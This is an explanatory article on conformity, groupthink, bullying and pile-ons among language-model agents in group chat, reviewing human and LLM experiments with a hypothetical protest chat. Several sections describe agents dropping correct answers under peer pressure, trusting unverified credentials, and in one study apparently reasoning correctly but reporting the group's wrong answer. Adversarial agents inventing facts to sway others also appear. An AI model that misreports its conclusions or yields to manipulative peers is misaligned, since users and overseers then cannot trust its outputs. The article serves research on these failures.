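# Peer pressure, groupthink, bullying and pile-ons among language-model agents in group chat

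## The four failures and the protest example

Peer pressure, groupthink, bullying and pile-ons are terms from the study of human groups that researchers now also apply to groups of language models. A language model is a program that reads text and produces text to follow it. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with a role or a goal, reads messages, and produces messages or actions. Developers put several agents into one conversation to work on a problem together or to simulate a social situation, such as a public meeting. The other participants' messages can help an agent by supplying a fact it lacks, but they can also lead it to drop a correct answer, go along with a bad group decision, or turn on another participant.

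### How a group chat of agents works

A controlling program runs the conversation and keeps the transcript. On each agent's turn, the program assembles the agent's context, which is all the text the model reads before writing its next message. The context usually contains the agent's instructions, followed by everything the participants have written so far, with each message under its author's name. The program then adds the model's new message to the transcript, and it becomes part of every other agent's context. Some programs fix the order of turns and others let a model choose the next speaker, but the process is otherwise the same.

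In *Conformity in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used about the simplest setup possible. In the prompt, they told the model that it was one participant in an experiment, asked a question, listed the other participants' answers and then gave the model its turn. The others were scripted peers, invented participants whose answers the experimenters wrote. Their advantage is that the pressure stays the same in every trial. A live peer is another model that answers freely. The agent under test may be unable to tell scripted peers from live ones, since both reach it as lines of text under a name.

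The instructions often contain a persona, which is the character, role or opinion assigned to the agent. If the persona takes 100 words and six participants each write an 80-word message per round, the transcript runs to 4,800 words after ten rounds, and the persona makes up about 2% of what the model reads. The persona can have more influence than its length suggests, because developers train models to give instructions extra weight. But little besides that text keeps the agent in its role, since the model's parameters normally stay the same throughout the chat. An early insult or mistake also stays in the transcript, so every agent reads it again on each later turn.

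### Conformity, and when following the group is justified

An agent conforms when it moves its stated answer or conduct towards the group's because the group expressed it. An agent that would have given the group's answer anyway has not conformed, so testing for conformity requires a record of what the agent says alone.

The standard design comes from the psychologist Solomon Asch. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes groups of seven to nine college men who said aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. All but one man in each group were working for Asch. On 12 of the 18 trials, Asch's helpers agreed on a wrong line, and the one real subject, near the end of the row, answered after hearing them. People without such pressure get this task wrong less than 1% of the time, but Asch's 123 subjects accepted the majority's wrong answer in 36.8% of their choices. About a quarter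 never did, and a few did nearly every time.

Subjects erred 3.6% of the time against one opponent, 13.6% against two and 31.8% against three, and larger majorities added little. Breaking the majority's unanimity had a much bigger effect than enlarging it further. With a partner who gave the right answers, subjects made a quarter as many errors. Errors fell to 9% even when a dissenter picked a worse line than the majority.

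These results have held up fairly well. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment in Bern with 210 participants and found an error rate of 33%, or 25% when correct answers earned money. They also tried political statements, where people conformed 38% of the time. An earlier meta-analysis they cite found an average of 25% across 44 close replications, so Asch's own figure is probably on the high side. Even so, most answers in both his study and theirs went against the majority.

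Some of Asch's subjects told him afterwards that they had yielded because they concluded the others were right. Others said they had not wanted to spoil his results. Deutsch and Gerard's *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* gave this distinction its usual terms. People yield to informational influence when they take others' answers as evidence of what is true, and to normative influence when they want to agree or fit in, whatever they think is true. Deutsch and Gerard had subjects sit behind partitions and answer by pressing buttons, and told some of them that the most accurate groups would win theatre tickets. Those subjects made an average of 12.47 errors in the majority's direction, compared with 5.92 for subjects who had not been told about a group prize. Seven of the fifteen subjects in the prize condition spontaneously mentioned an obligation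 to the others, while nobody in the comparison condition did.

Both kinds of influence usually operate at once, and the way to separate them is to compare public with private answers. Sowden, Koletsi and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity*, cite a line-judging experiment in which conformity fell from 43% in public to 12.5% in private. The error rate without any pressure was 1%. On the simplest reading, most of the effect was normative and a smaller part, about 11 or 12 percentage points, was informational. (That reading may understate the informational part. People who write privately while everyone else speaks may come to regard themselves as outsiders, and lean away from the group for that reason.)

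The distinction between normative and informational influence needs some care with language models, because it concerns motives, and a model's account of its own motives is weak evidence. An experimenter can still compare what an agent says in the chat with what it says when questioned apart from the group. If the agent assents in the chat but privately keeps its original answer, the pattern is that of normative influence. If its private answer has changed too, the pattern is that of informational influence. The transcript has to stay in the context when the agent is questioned privately, just as the human subjects had heard the others before they wrote anything down. Without the transcript, the model only gives its starting answer again. With agents, unlike people, an experimenter can copy the context and ask the question both publicly and privately at the same moment in the conversation.

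An agent is sometimes right to yield to its peers. Suppose a question has three possible answers, and an agent gives A a probability of 95% and B the remaining 5%. Three peers answer B. Each peer is right 70% of the time and picks each of the two wrong answers 15% of the time. One vote for B then multiplies the odds of B against A by about 4.7 (0.70 divided by 0.15). Three independent votes multiply them by about 102, which raises the probability of B to 84%, so the agent should switch. If the second and third peers just copied the first, the three votes count as only one. B then reaches only 20%, and the agent should stay with A. The transcript may look the same in both cases. Whether the agent should switch depends on how reliable the peers are and how independently they reached their answers.

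So a low rate of yielding is not good in itself, and two separate rates are more informative. Resistance is the rate at which a model keeps a correct answer when its peers give a wrong one. Receptivity is the rate at which it accepts a correct answer from its peers after making a mistake. A model that repeats whatever its peers say has perfect receptivity and no resistance. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) measured yielding to wrong peers and to correct peers and, somewhat confusingly, called both a conformity rate, though it noted that yielding to correct peers could be beneficial.

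Conformity is also closely related to sycophancy, a model's habit of agreeing with its user. Zhu and colleagues link sycophancy to training on human preferences, which may lead models to give answers that appeal to the evaluator whether or not they are correct. A conforming model instead follows the other participants. The two can be hard to distinguish because some chat software passes other agents' messages to the model in the format meant for the user's messages. An experimenter can separate them by having the user alone make a wrong claim in one run and several peers make the same claim in another.

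### Groupthink and group polarization

Groupthink occurs when a group makes a poor decision because agreement crowds out doubt, dissent and unshared information. Unlike conformity, it concerns the group's decision, and it can happen without anyone changing their answer, as when a member who knows a fact that counts against the group's view never mentions it. A bad decision alone doesn't show groupthink, since the group may have decided badly because nobody had the relevant fact.

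The writer William H. Whyte coined the word "groupthink" in 1952, and the Yale psychologist Irving Janis developed a theory of it twenty years later. His main cases were the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961 and the lack of preparation for the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor. Janis argued that members of close-knit groups under stress keep their doubts to themselves, take silence as agreement, and shield the group from unwelcome information.

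The theory is much better known than it is well supported. Janis chose cases that had ended in disaster, so they don't show how often groups with the same habits decide well. *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, a review of the research, says that historical case studies have mainly helped develop the theory. In 1998 Roderick Kramer re-examined the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions using newer records. He concluded that Kennedy and Johnson had taken more outside advice than Janis had acknowledged, and had relied more on their own reading of the situation than on any group consensus. Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues write in *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness* that experiments have given "only weak support". These researchers did produce poor decisions of the kind Janis described, by giving groups a label and threatening the members' self-esteem. Aldag (2022), in *Groupthink*, objects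 that textbooks and the press present the idea as established fact.

A more modest claim about groupthink holds despite these doubts. *Making better decisions in groups* finds a common theme in the many uses of the word, which is that group members lose their independence. This happens when they are already too alike, or when they adapt to each other as they talk. They then make the same errors, so pooling their judgments helps less than it should. We can apply this to agents without assuming anything about stress or loyalty, because six agents that run on the same model are very alike before the conversation starts.

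Group polarization is a related effect in which discussion moves a like-minded group to a more extreme position than its members began with. Mock juries are the textbook example. After deliberating, jurors often settled on punitive damages higher or lower than any of them had favoured beforehand, and groups that began lenient became more lenient. Polarization moves the group as a whole, whereas conformity alone would only draw its members towards one another. *GILCID*, a framework for measuring groupthink among language-model agents, treats polarization as one of the phenomena that accompany groupthink.

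### Bullying and pile-ons

Bullying is repeated demeaning, threatening or coercive messages from one or more participants to a weaker or isolated one. A pile-on is a run of hostile messages by several participants against one target, in which earlier attacks make later ones more likely. One agent can bully another over a long conversation, whereas a pile-on may be over in a minute, and no single message in it has to be very bad. Both definitions are based on the messages, so they apply whether the target is a person or a program, and regardless of whether a program can suffer.

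If a developer writes into five personas that they should insult the official at every opportunity, the resulting insults mostly show that the models follow instructions. Building such agents may still be a bad idea, but the insults are little evidence of how groups affect agents. A better test is to put one of the agents alone with its opponent. If it is just as abusive there, the persona or the model explains the abuse, and five such agents together are not a pile-on. The abuse is a pile-on if it appears or worsens only after others have attacked.

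### The protest chat

A single made-up case can illustrate all four failures. A city plans to build a road through a park. Five agents play protesters who oppose the plan, each with its own persona, such as a shopkeeper or a parent whose children use the playground. After they have talked among themselves for a while, a sixth participant joins the chat as the city official who defends the plan. Everyone can read in the planning document that the city will fell 40 of the park's 200 trees. Only one protester's instructions include the fact that the period for written objections ends on Friday.

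Before the official arrives, the risks are groupthink and polarization. The five may agree on a blockade next month without anyone mentioning the Friday deadline. They may begin by asking for a narrower road and end by demanding that the mayor resign.

Once the official is there, the chat resembles Asch's room, with one participant facing a unanimous group. Unlike Asch's subjects, though, the official has instructions to disagree and is an outsider to the group. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* lists a 2019 replication from Bosnia and Herzegovina in which students conformed more to a majority from their own group than to one from another group. Whether models do the same is an open question, but if they do, each protester is under more pressure from the other four than the official is from all five.

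Four kinds of conduct count as failures in this chat. Each has a legitimate counterpart that can look similar at a glance.

| Failure | What it looks like | Legitimate counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse | Protesters call the official a parasite and mock every reply | They tell the official that the plan is bad and the figures do not convince them |
| Threats | A protester promises to find out where the official lives | A protester promises to campaign against the mayor |
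| Assent to a false claim | The official agrees that all 200 trees will go, because five protesters have said so | The official corrects a wrong number after a protester quotes the document |
| Abandoning the assigned position without a reason | The official calls for the plan's withdrawal after the fifth message demanding it | The official concedes the route after a protester shows that another one costs less and spares the trees |

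The last row is the hardest to judge, because a language model can write a plausible reason for almost any change of mind. One workable test is whether the argument would have moved the official if a single protester had made it once. Repetition by the other four should add nothing, because the developer assigned all five agents their opposition to the road. Their agreement is therefore no evidence that the road is a bad idea, unlike the three votes in the earlier calculation, which were strong evidence because they were independent.

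The same standards apply to the protesters. They fail if they drop their objections because the official greeted them politely, or if they read the document and still claim that all 200 trees will be cut down. Anger doesn't count as a failure, and neither does a chat that ends with nobody persuaded.

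## Experiments with scripted majorities

Much of the evidence on conformity in language models comes from experiments with scripted peers. Experimenters first ask the model a question with no peers present, then ask it again in a fresh context that includes the peers' unanimous wrong answer. They usually count only the questions the model first answered correctly, and report the share of trials in which it adopts the peers' answer as the conformity rate.

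### One trial, step by step

Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, used this design on twelve open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. In one of their school science questions, a student proposes that a plant's growth rate will be proportional to how long it is exposed to light each day. The model has to classify the proposal as a conclusion (A), a hypothesis (B), a theory (C) or a statement (D). The correct answer is B.

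| Stage | What the model reads | How the experimenters score it |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | The question, the four options and an instruction to reply with a letter only | B sends the question on to the next stage, and any other answer removes it |
| With peers | The same text, plus seven lines in which Participants 1 to 7 each answer C, and a notice that it is now the model's turn | B is resistance, C is conformity, and A or D is an error of some other kind |

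The peers give no reasons, and the model doesn't see its own earlier answer. Soffer and her co-authors ran 100 such trials for each combination of model, task and condition. The nine tasks ranged from comparing lines to logical deduction. With seven unanimous peers, the models conformed in 13.3% of trials on average. One small model, Llama-3.2-3B, conformed in 40.8%, and the other eleven averaged about 11%.

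The solo stage is a weak check on whether a model knows the answer, because a model that guesses among four options will be right a quarter of the time. A majority can easily change a lucky guess, which seems to account for some of the highest conformity rates. In the combinations of model and task where conformity exceeded Asch's human rate, the models' median accuracy when answering alone was 48.5%, compared with 69.0% in the other combinations.

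Zhu and colleagues tested whether a list of wrong answers confuses a model even when the answers disagree. They gave Llama-3-8B peers whose answers varied at random. Longer lists of these varied answers had little effect on its accuracy, while longer lists of identical wrong answers lowered it significantly, so the drop comes from the peers' agreement.

### Peers with a track record

BenchForm, which Weng and colleagues published in January 2025, was the first large benchmark of this kind. The models it tested are now several generations old, so its exact rates are mainly of historical interest. But unlike most later experiments, it covered situations where an agent has already seen its peers be right or wrong, as an agent in a real group chat usually has.

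BenchForm has 3,299 multiple-choice reasoning questions, one subject agent and six scripted ones. Its five protocols differ in what the scripted agents do:

- In the baseline, the subject answers alone.
- Under Correct Guidance, all six peers give the right answer just before the subject's turn.
- Under Wrong Guidance, they all give the same wrong answer.
- Under Trust, they answer correctly for several rounds and then all give a wrong answer in the last round.
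- Under Doubt, they answer wrongly for several rounds and then all give the right answer in the last round.

Across the largest models from five series, the subject lost 23.5% of its originally correct answers under Wrong Guidance and 31.3% under Trust. A good record therefore seems to make a wrong majority more persuasive. Llama3-70B's rate under Trust also rose as the shared history grew, from 33.9% after one earlier round to 44.4% after five.

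The average under Doubt was higher still, at 47.2%, but here the rate measures how often the subject drops a correct answer after its discredited peers give that same answer in the final round. Weng and colleagues call this a conformity rate as well, though the behavior is closer to contrariness.

BenchForm's most striking result about the size of the majority belongs to the Doubt protocol. Llama3-70B's rate fell from 69.9% to 32.6% when the number of peers who shared an answer shrank from six to three. This is easy to misread as showing that a smaller majority makes it easier to stand by the truth. What it shows is that Llama3-70B turned against a correct answer less often when fewer previously mistaken peers backed it. (Three out of six is also no longer a majority.)

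Qwen2-72B's rate moved in the opposite direction, rising from 30.0% to 39.9% when one of the six peers disagreed with the others. Weng and colleagues attribute these numbers to the Trust protocol, but 30.0% is the Doubt rate in their main results, so it isn't clear which protocol they describe.

A model's resistance to wrong peers has to be read alongside its receptivity to correct ones, because a good participant in a discussion needs both. In the benchmark, Qwen2-7B accepted the right answer from its peers on 98.7% of the questions it had missed, but it also gave up 95.3% of its correct answers to wrong peers. Llama3.1-70B gave up only 9.2% of its correct answers, but it also corrected just 12.0% of its mistakes.

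### What a single dissenter does

In Asch's experiments, one partner who gave the right answers cut participants' errors to a quarter of their level under a unanimous majority. The evidence that the same holds for language models is poor. If it did, developers would have a simple safeguard, since one honest agent could protect the rest.

Soffer and colleagues had one of the seven peers give the correct answer while the other six gave the wrong one. Average conformity was 14.1% with this ally, statistically indistinguishable from the 13.3% without one. But all four models with 27 billion parameters or more conformed less with an ally, though only by 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points. Five of the eight smaller models conformed more, Qwen2.5-7B by 9.6 points.

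Adding more allies eventually reduced conformity, but the pattern differed by model size. In the large models, conformity fell with each ally, from 7.1% with none to 1.3% with three. In the models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, it rose from 10.4% with no ally to 13.5% with one, then fell to 11.5% with two, 6.0% with three and 2.9% with four, when the correct peers outnumbered the wrong ones. The smaller models seem to have been roughly counting votes.

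In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) found a similar threshold with a rather different setup. They gave one representative agent the written opinions of five peers and asked it for a final decision. They instructed between zero and five of the peers to argue for a chosen wrong answer. Most representative models stayed accurate against one or two of these adversaries, then lost accuracy sharply at three, when the adversaries became the majority. With all five against it, Gemma3 12B was right less than 10% of the time. Qwen2.5 7B and Claude 3.5 Haiku began to lose accuracy with the first adversary.

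Dissent reduced conformity in some other experiments. When Zhu and colleagues added a peer who gave a different wrong answer, conformity fell in Gemma2 and Llama3, the models that had conformed most. Mistral and Qwen2 changed less, but they had conformed less to begin with. *Conformity and social impact on AI agents* (2026), a preprint by Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia, adapts Asch's experiment to models that read images. Soffer and colleagues report that even a small share of correct peers reduced conformity in that experiment, and that an even split nearly eliminated it. But they also cite a multiple-choice experiment by Liu and colleagues in which one correct ally increased conformity in most of the models.

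Comparing Soffer's results with Zhu's suggests that a peer who repeats the right answer helps less than one who adds another wrong answer, although we would expect it to help at least as much. The models, tasks and prompts all differ, and any of them could explain the result. For now, a developer shouldn't count on a lone dissenter. In the protest chat, one protester who correctly says that the city will fell 40 trees may help much less than Asch's dissenting partner did.

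### Who the peers are

The protest chat divides into two sides, and human subjects tend to conform more to their own side. The small and medium-sized open models that Soffer and colleagues tested do too, though the effect is modest.

The experiment assigned group membership through one sentence in the model's instructions and a label beside each peer's answer. Some trials divided the participants into Blue and Green groups, which had no further meaning. Others divided them into AI assistants and humans, or into the model's own family and GPT models. Averaged over these groupings, a wrong majority from the model's own group raised conformity from 13.3% to 16.7%, and one from the other group lowered it to 7.6%. In the human experiment that inspired the design, a majority from the participant's own group raised conformity from 32% to 58%, and one from the other group lowered it to 8%.

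The table gives the rates with and without one correct ally.

| Wrong majority | No ally | Ally from the model's group | Ally from the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the model's group | 16.7% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
| From the other group | 7.6% | 5.2% | 8.3% |

The 21.4% is the most worrying result, because the model followed its own group more often when an outsider contradicted the group with the correct answer than when nobody objected. The official in the protest chat is such an outsider. If the protesters respond in the same way, a correction from the official could make them more likely to stick to their mistake.

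The increase from an in-group majority is the less certain result, at only 3.5 points, with a p-value of 0.02 across twelve models from just three families. The decrease from an out-group majority is larger and better supported. Oddly, it was greatest for the meaningless colours, where conformity fell to 4.2%, and absent for majorities labelled as human, which had about as much influence as unlabelled ones. The human result may arise because training teaches models to take human input seriously, or because the models assume unlabelled participants are human.

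Claims of trustworthiness had a bigger effect than group membership. When the prompt didn't mention the model's own standing, conformity was 19.6% if the wrong peers had a safety credential and 6.2% if they lacked one. Conformity was highest, at 35.8%, when a wrong majority had the credential and the lone correct peer didn't. The credential was an unverified statement in the prompt, and any participant in an ordinary chat could make the same claim about itself.

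### How the peers put their case

People in a real discussion don't answer with only a letter. Zhu and colleagues varied the scripted peers' tone but kept their answers the same. Models with seven to nine billion parameters conformed more when peers used a conversational phrase such as "I think it is" than when they gave only the answer, and even more when the peers sounded sure. When the peers expressed uncertainty, conformity fell in Gemma2 and Llama3 but rose in Mistral and Qwen2.

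Ko and colleagues went further and had their adversarial peers write arguments. These peers were only partly scripted, because the experimenters fixed the wrong answer but a model wrote the arguments for it. The model was allowed to invent facts and authorities.

Better models generally did more damage as adversaries. When the representative agent was Qwen2.5 7B, its accuracy fell as larger or more capable models replaced its adversaries. In several tasks, however, adversaries running on Qwen2.5 14B did more damage to a Qwen representative than adversaries running on GPT-4o, the more capable model. Ko and colleagues suggest that arguments from the same model family are more persuasive because their style is familiar. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't separate style from other things that related models share, such as blind spots.

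Argument length mattered even with a single adversary. Ko and colleagues extended the adversary's argument for a false answer from one sentence to three paragraphs, using questions about short stories that test for social stereotypes. The accuracy of Qwen2.5 7B fell by about 3 to 4 points. Qwen2.5 14B hardly changed when the story left the answer open and the correct response was "unknown", but it lost about 10 points when the story stated the answer. A longer argument may contain more apparent evidence, so length alone may not explain these drops.

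Rhetoric had less consistent effects. The experimenters told three adversaries to stress their own expertise, give structured logical arguments, or appeal to emotion. None of these styles lowered Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy more than the majority alone did, and some raised it slightly. Appeals to expertise and logic lowered Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy on academic questions. All three styles lowered its accuracy by up to 7 points on the stories that didn't state the answer, but had no effect on those that did.

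The absolute rates in this experiment are hard to interpret because Ko and colleagues instructed the representative to integrate the perspectives of all the agents, to choose its answer based on their responses, and not to explain. An agent that goes with three out of five opinions is arguably doing what it was told, so the collapse at three adversaries is much less convincing as evidence of weak judgment. The comparisons between short and long arguments, or weak and strong adversaries, avoid this problem because the instruction was the same throughout.

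### How plausible the wrong answer is

Nearly all of the results so far come from models that were small or old by late 2026. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) tested six recent models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. It used few questions and repeated each one many times, which avoids the problem of lucky guesses.

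They took ten sentences with a missing word and had each model fill each blank 100 times. A word that the model wrote in at least 5% of these trials counted as one of its preferred words. Another model then supplied words that the tested model had never written for that blank, at three distances in meaning from its favourite: near, medium and far. Finally, the tested model chose among four options, 100 times alone and 100 times with each of 1, 2, 5 and 10 peers who all backed whichever of two target words it had chosen less often alone. If $k_0$ of the $N_0$ solo trials and $k_n$ of the $N_n$ trials with $n$ peers went to that word, the conformity shift is

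$$\Delta_n = \frac{k_n}{N_n} - \frac{k_0}{N_0}.$$

The size of the shift depended strongly on how plausible the peers' word was. With ten peers, models shifted by an average of 49 percentage points towards the peers' word when it was another of their own preferred words. When it was a word the model had never written, the average shift was 30 points if the meaning was near, 24 if it was medium, and zero if it was far. All six models showed this pattern to different degrees. Claude Opus 5.5 shifted by 33 points towards another of its preferred words, and Gemini 3.8 Flash by 73.

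The average shift toward the peers' choice grew with the number of peers up to five, then changed by less than three points between five and ten. For GPT-6 Sol, the shift shrank as more peers were added. In a sentence about the destruction of a rainforest, it never chose "indiscriminate" over "wanton" when alone, but it did so in 64% of trials after two peers had chosen it, 49% after five and 29% after ten. Occasionally a model became less likely to choose a word after peers had chosen it. One model picked "deserted" to describe a gallery in 43% of its solo trials but in only 2% after five peers had picked it.

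"Anxiety" and "dread" are both reasonable words for what a student feels at the sight of trigonometry, so a model that changes from one to the other has made no error. Comparing the 49 points with Asch's 36.8% therefore doesn't show that frontier models conform more than people. The zero is more relevant to resistance, because these models almost never went along when the peers backed a word that changed the meaning of the sentence.

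This suggests that in the protest chat, a frontier model playing the official probably wouldn't agree that all 200 trees will be felled if its document gives the number as 40, but it might accept the protesters' description of the felling as "devastating" rather than "limited". Rajasekaran and Vasileiou suspect that a few agents could lead a model far from its own view through a series of small, plausible steps, but their experiment didn't test this, since each trial had only one step.

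### Evidence or agreement

Much of what these experiments found fits informational rather than normative influence. Zhu and colleagues found that models conformed more on questions where their initial confidence was low (p < 0.001). Across 57 academic subjects, Llama-3-8B's conformity rose as its accuracy fell (correlation −0.78). Soffer and colleagues found that each model tended to conform most on the tasks that were hardest for the other models. A person using other people's answers sensibly would also tend to rely on them more when unsure or when the task was hard.

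Rajasekaran and Vasileiou associate shifts between a model's preferred words with informational influence, and shifts towards words it had never written with normative influence. They say these terms are labels for the two settings, not claims about what a model experiences. Even the labels seem doubtful, because a word can be acceptable to a model without appearing in 100 attempts, particularly if it is a near-synonym of the favourite. Asch's subjects accepted lines that were plainly the wrong length, so one would also expect a wish to fit in to cause some movement towards the far words, but there was none.

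The effect of the Blue and Green labels is harder to explain as a response to evidence, because a peer's colour gives no information about whether it knows the answer. Soffer and colleagues think the most likely source is training text full of people who trust insiders and doubt strangers. A model could learn that habit without any motive, so the effect doesn't show that the models want to belong.

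The boldest claim that models agree with others despite knowing better comes from *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Shehata and Li, 2026). Shehata and Li gave GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 a lookup problem in which the model had to connect three facts, scattered among log entries, to find an identifier. Every prompt also contained a wrong identifier, presented as a preliminary guess. Some trials included no other agents. In others, the prompt either named one auditor who had expressed no view or described two, three or five named auditors as having unanimously settled on the wrong identifier. The experiment used 100 background texts from each of three datasets and 25 line-ups of auditors, for a total of 22,500 trials across the three models.

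Without auditors, the models adopted the wrong identifier at most 2% of the time. With two auditors, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 100% to 23% when the background text came from software bug reports, and to 43% when it came from a set of tasks for AI assistants. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy never fell below 59%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never adopted the wrong identifier in any condition. The wrong identifier was in the prompt even without auditors, so the additional errors came from the statement about the auditors.

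Shehata and Li then compared GPT-5.4's final answers with its written working. A judge from another model family scored the working on how many of the three facts it cited. With two auditors and the software texts, the working scored 0.68 out of 1, but only 23% of the final answers were correct. They conclude that the model often worked out the right identifier but reported the group's instead.

This may well happen, but the comparison doesn't establish how often. A model can cite the relevant facts and still draw the wrong conclusion, and working that cites no facts still scores 0.2. Two averages also can't show that good working and a bad answer occurred in the same trials. The measure fails on the assistant tasks, where GPT-5.4's working scored about 0.21 without auditors even though every answer was right. Shehata and Li acknowledge this and restrict the inference to settings where the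 model normally writes out its derivation.

The auditors also aren't ordinary peers. According to the prompt, they will evaluate the model's output and correct its errors, so agreeing with them resembles deference to an examiner as much as conformity to a group. And when the background texts were ordinary conversations, GPT-5.4's accuracy had already fallen from 98% to 25% with a single auditor who endorsed nothing, a drop that conformity can't explain.

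None of these experiments quite compares a model's public answer with its private one. Weng and colleagues came closest in a follow-up that asked two models why they had chosen answers on which they had conformed, and what they would choose if asked again. Llama3-70B changed its answer in 151 of 254 cases, and Qwen2-72B in 32 of 260. This could mean that Llama3-70B had often gone along without being persuaded, while Qwen2-72B had changed its mind. Llama3-70B may instead have yielded to the questioner, because the follow-up questions hint that the original answer was wrong.

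The informational reading has more support, but it isn't the whole explanation. It also isn't reassuring, because a model can treat its peers' answers as evidence and still weigh them badly, for example by counting seven copies of one opinion as seven separate opinions.

### Answering without reasoning

In many of these experiments, the model must answer immediately, which makes scoring easier but gives it no chance to work the problem out. When Soffer and colleagues repeated their trials with an instruction to reason first, average conformity fell by about half, from 13.3% to 6.7%, and most of the effects of group identity shrank until they were no longer statistically significant.

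Reasoning doesn't eliminate conformity, however. Ko and colleagues used o4-mini, which reasons internally before it answers, as their representative agent, and its accuracy still dropped markedly once three of the five peers argued for the wrong answer. GPT-5.4 wrote out its reasoning in Shehata and Li's experiment and still did very badly. Reasoning may also make models less willing to accept a correct consensus, so a lower conformity rate isn't entirely good.

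Which rate is more realistic depends on the deployment. Agents in a group chat normally write sentences and can do some reasoning before they answer, which suggests the lower rate. But reasoning takes time and money, so developers who run many agents have an incentive to limit it.

### From quiz items to moral and political positions

The experiments above mostly use questions with an answer key, but there is no answer key for whether the city should build the road. If an agent changes its position after hearing five protesters, experimenters can't mark the change as an error the way they could mark "theory" wrong in the plant question.

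Zhu and colleagues are the main exception. Besides quiz items, they used two sets of questions about political and social opinions, and counted how often a model switched from its initial answer to its peers' unanimous one. The pattern resembled that for factual questions, with more conformity as the number of peers grew. A dissenting peer reduced conformity about as much as on factual questions, whereas in an older human experiment dissent had helped less with opinions. This is evidence that peers can move a model's political answers, but it comes from small models choosing an option in a single reply. Developers train newer models more heavily on how to handle contested questions, which could make their answers firmer or more evasive.

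The stereotype questions in Ko and colleagues' experiment mainly test careful reading under pressure, and have less to do with morality than they seem to. To answer correctly, a model has to find the answer in a short story or notice that the story doesn't give one.

Quiz experiments are most informative about one failure in the protest chat, the official's agreement with the false claim about the 200 trees, because that claim can be checked against a document. They are much less informative about whether the official will abandon the assigned position. None of the quiz subjects had a persona to defend, and the protesters can repeat their demand turn after turn. An agent might accept the false numbers but keep defending the road, or the reverse.

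## Group size and the strength of the majority

Live agents, unlike scripted peers, influence one another, so one option's small lead can grow until everyone agrees or shrink until it disappears. Researchers have mostly studied this in populations of agents that choose between two options and see the others' choices but not their reasons.

### The majority force

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, gave agents a minimal choice between two letters. Half the group started with k and half with z. The program picked an agent at random, showed it a list of all the other agents with their current letters, and asked which letter it wanted to support. The answer replaced the agent's old letter, and the program picked again. The agent didn't remember earlier rounds or see its own current letter, and the prompt contained no instruction to agree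 with the others.

For nine of the ten models tested, the agents' choices roughly followed a formula that physicists use for magnets:

$$P(m) = \frac{1}{2}\left[\tanh(\beta m) + 1\right], \qquad m = \frac{N_+ - N_-}{N}$$

Here $P(m)$ is the probability that the agent adopts the first option. $N_+$ and $N_-$ are the numbers of agents that currently hold the first and second options, and $N$ is the size of the group. The average opinion $m$ is therefore 0 when the group is evenly split, 1 when everyone holds the first option and −1 when everyone holds the second. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. The majority force $\beta$ measures how strongly a model follows the majority. At $\beta = 0$, the agent is equally likely to adopt either option.

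Suppose 35 of 50 agents hold the first option, so $m = 0.4$. The next agent adopts that option with a probability of 60% under a weak force ($\beta = 0.5$) and 92% under a strong one ($\beta = 3$). Since 70% of the group already holds the first option, the weak force tends to shrink its lead and the strong force tends to enlarge it. The boundary is at $\beta = 1$, below which the group keeps drifting back towards an even split.

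In groups of 50 where each agent updated about ten times, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus reached unanimity in all 20 runs, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did. Because the agents have no other reason to prefer either letter, the experiment measures how strongly a majority attracts them, not whether they make errors.

### The critical group size

A growing lead doesn't always end in unanimity. Even when everyone else agrees, an agent picks the other option with a probability of about $e^{-2\beta}$. A group of $N$ agents will have about $Ne^{-2\beta}$ holdouts at any time, and this number falls below one only when $\beta$ exceeds $\frac{1}{2}\ln N$. De Marzo and his co-authors reach the same threshold by a fuller derivation. The threshold is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. If $\beta$ lies between 1 and the threshold, most of the group agrees, but the time it needs to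 reach full agreement grows exponentially with its size.

For most of the models, the force itself also fell as the group grew. The cause is unclear. To test whether models lose count in a long list, the researchers asked them to name the more frequent letter in a sequence. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which couldn't follow a majority even in groups of 20, was right 80% of the time on nearly balanced sequences of 501 letters, slightly more often than GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers conclude that the social wording of the prompt is responsible, but this doesn't explain why a longer list of peers would have less influence. If the agents treated the answers as independent evidence, we'd expect a longer list to have more influence, since a 60% majority leads by 2 among 10 agents and by 100 among 500.

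As a group grows, the force falls and the threshold rises, and the critical group size is where they meet. It was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the force was still above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group tested. The critical size grew roughly exponentially with a model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. This growth is less surprising given that the threshold is logarithmic. If the force $\beta$ didn't vary with group size, the critical size would be $e^{2\beta}$, so increasing the force from 2 to 3 would raise the critical size from 55 to 403.

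The peer-reviewed version, *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*, appeared in 2026, but the models date from 2023 and 2024, and the weakening may not be general. In a follow-up described below, the same researchers measured the force for Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini in groups of 20 to 500, and found that it stayed about the same or rose slightly. The follow-up used real opinions instead of letters, so we can't tell whether the newer models or the new task explains the different result. A chat of six agents is far below all of these limits, so its small size doesn't protect against conformity.

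### Groups that settle against their own preference

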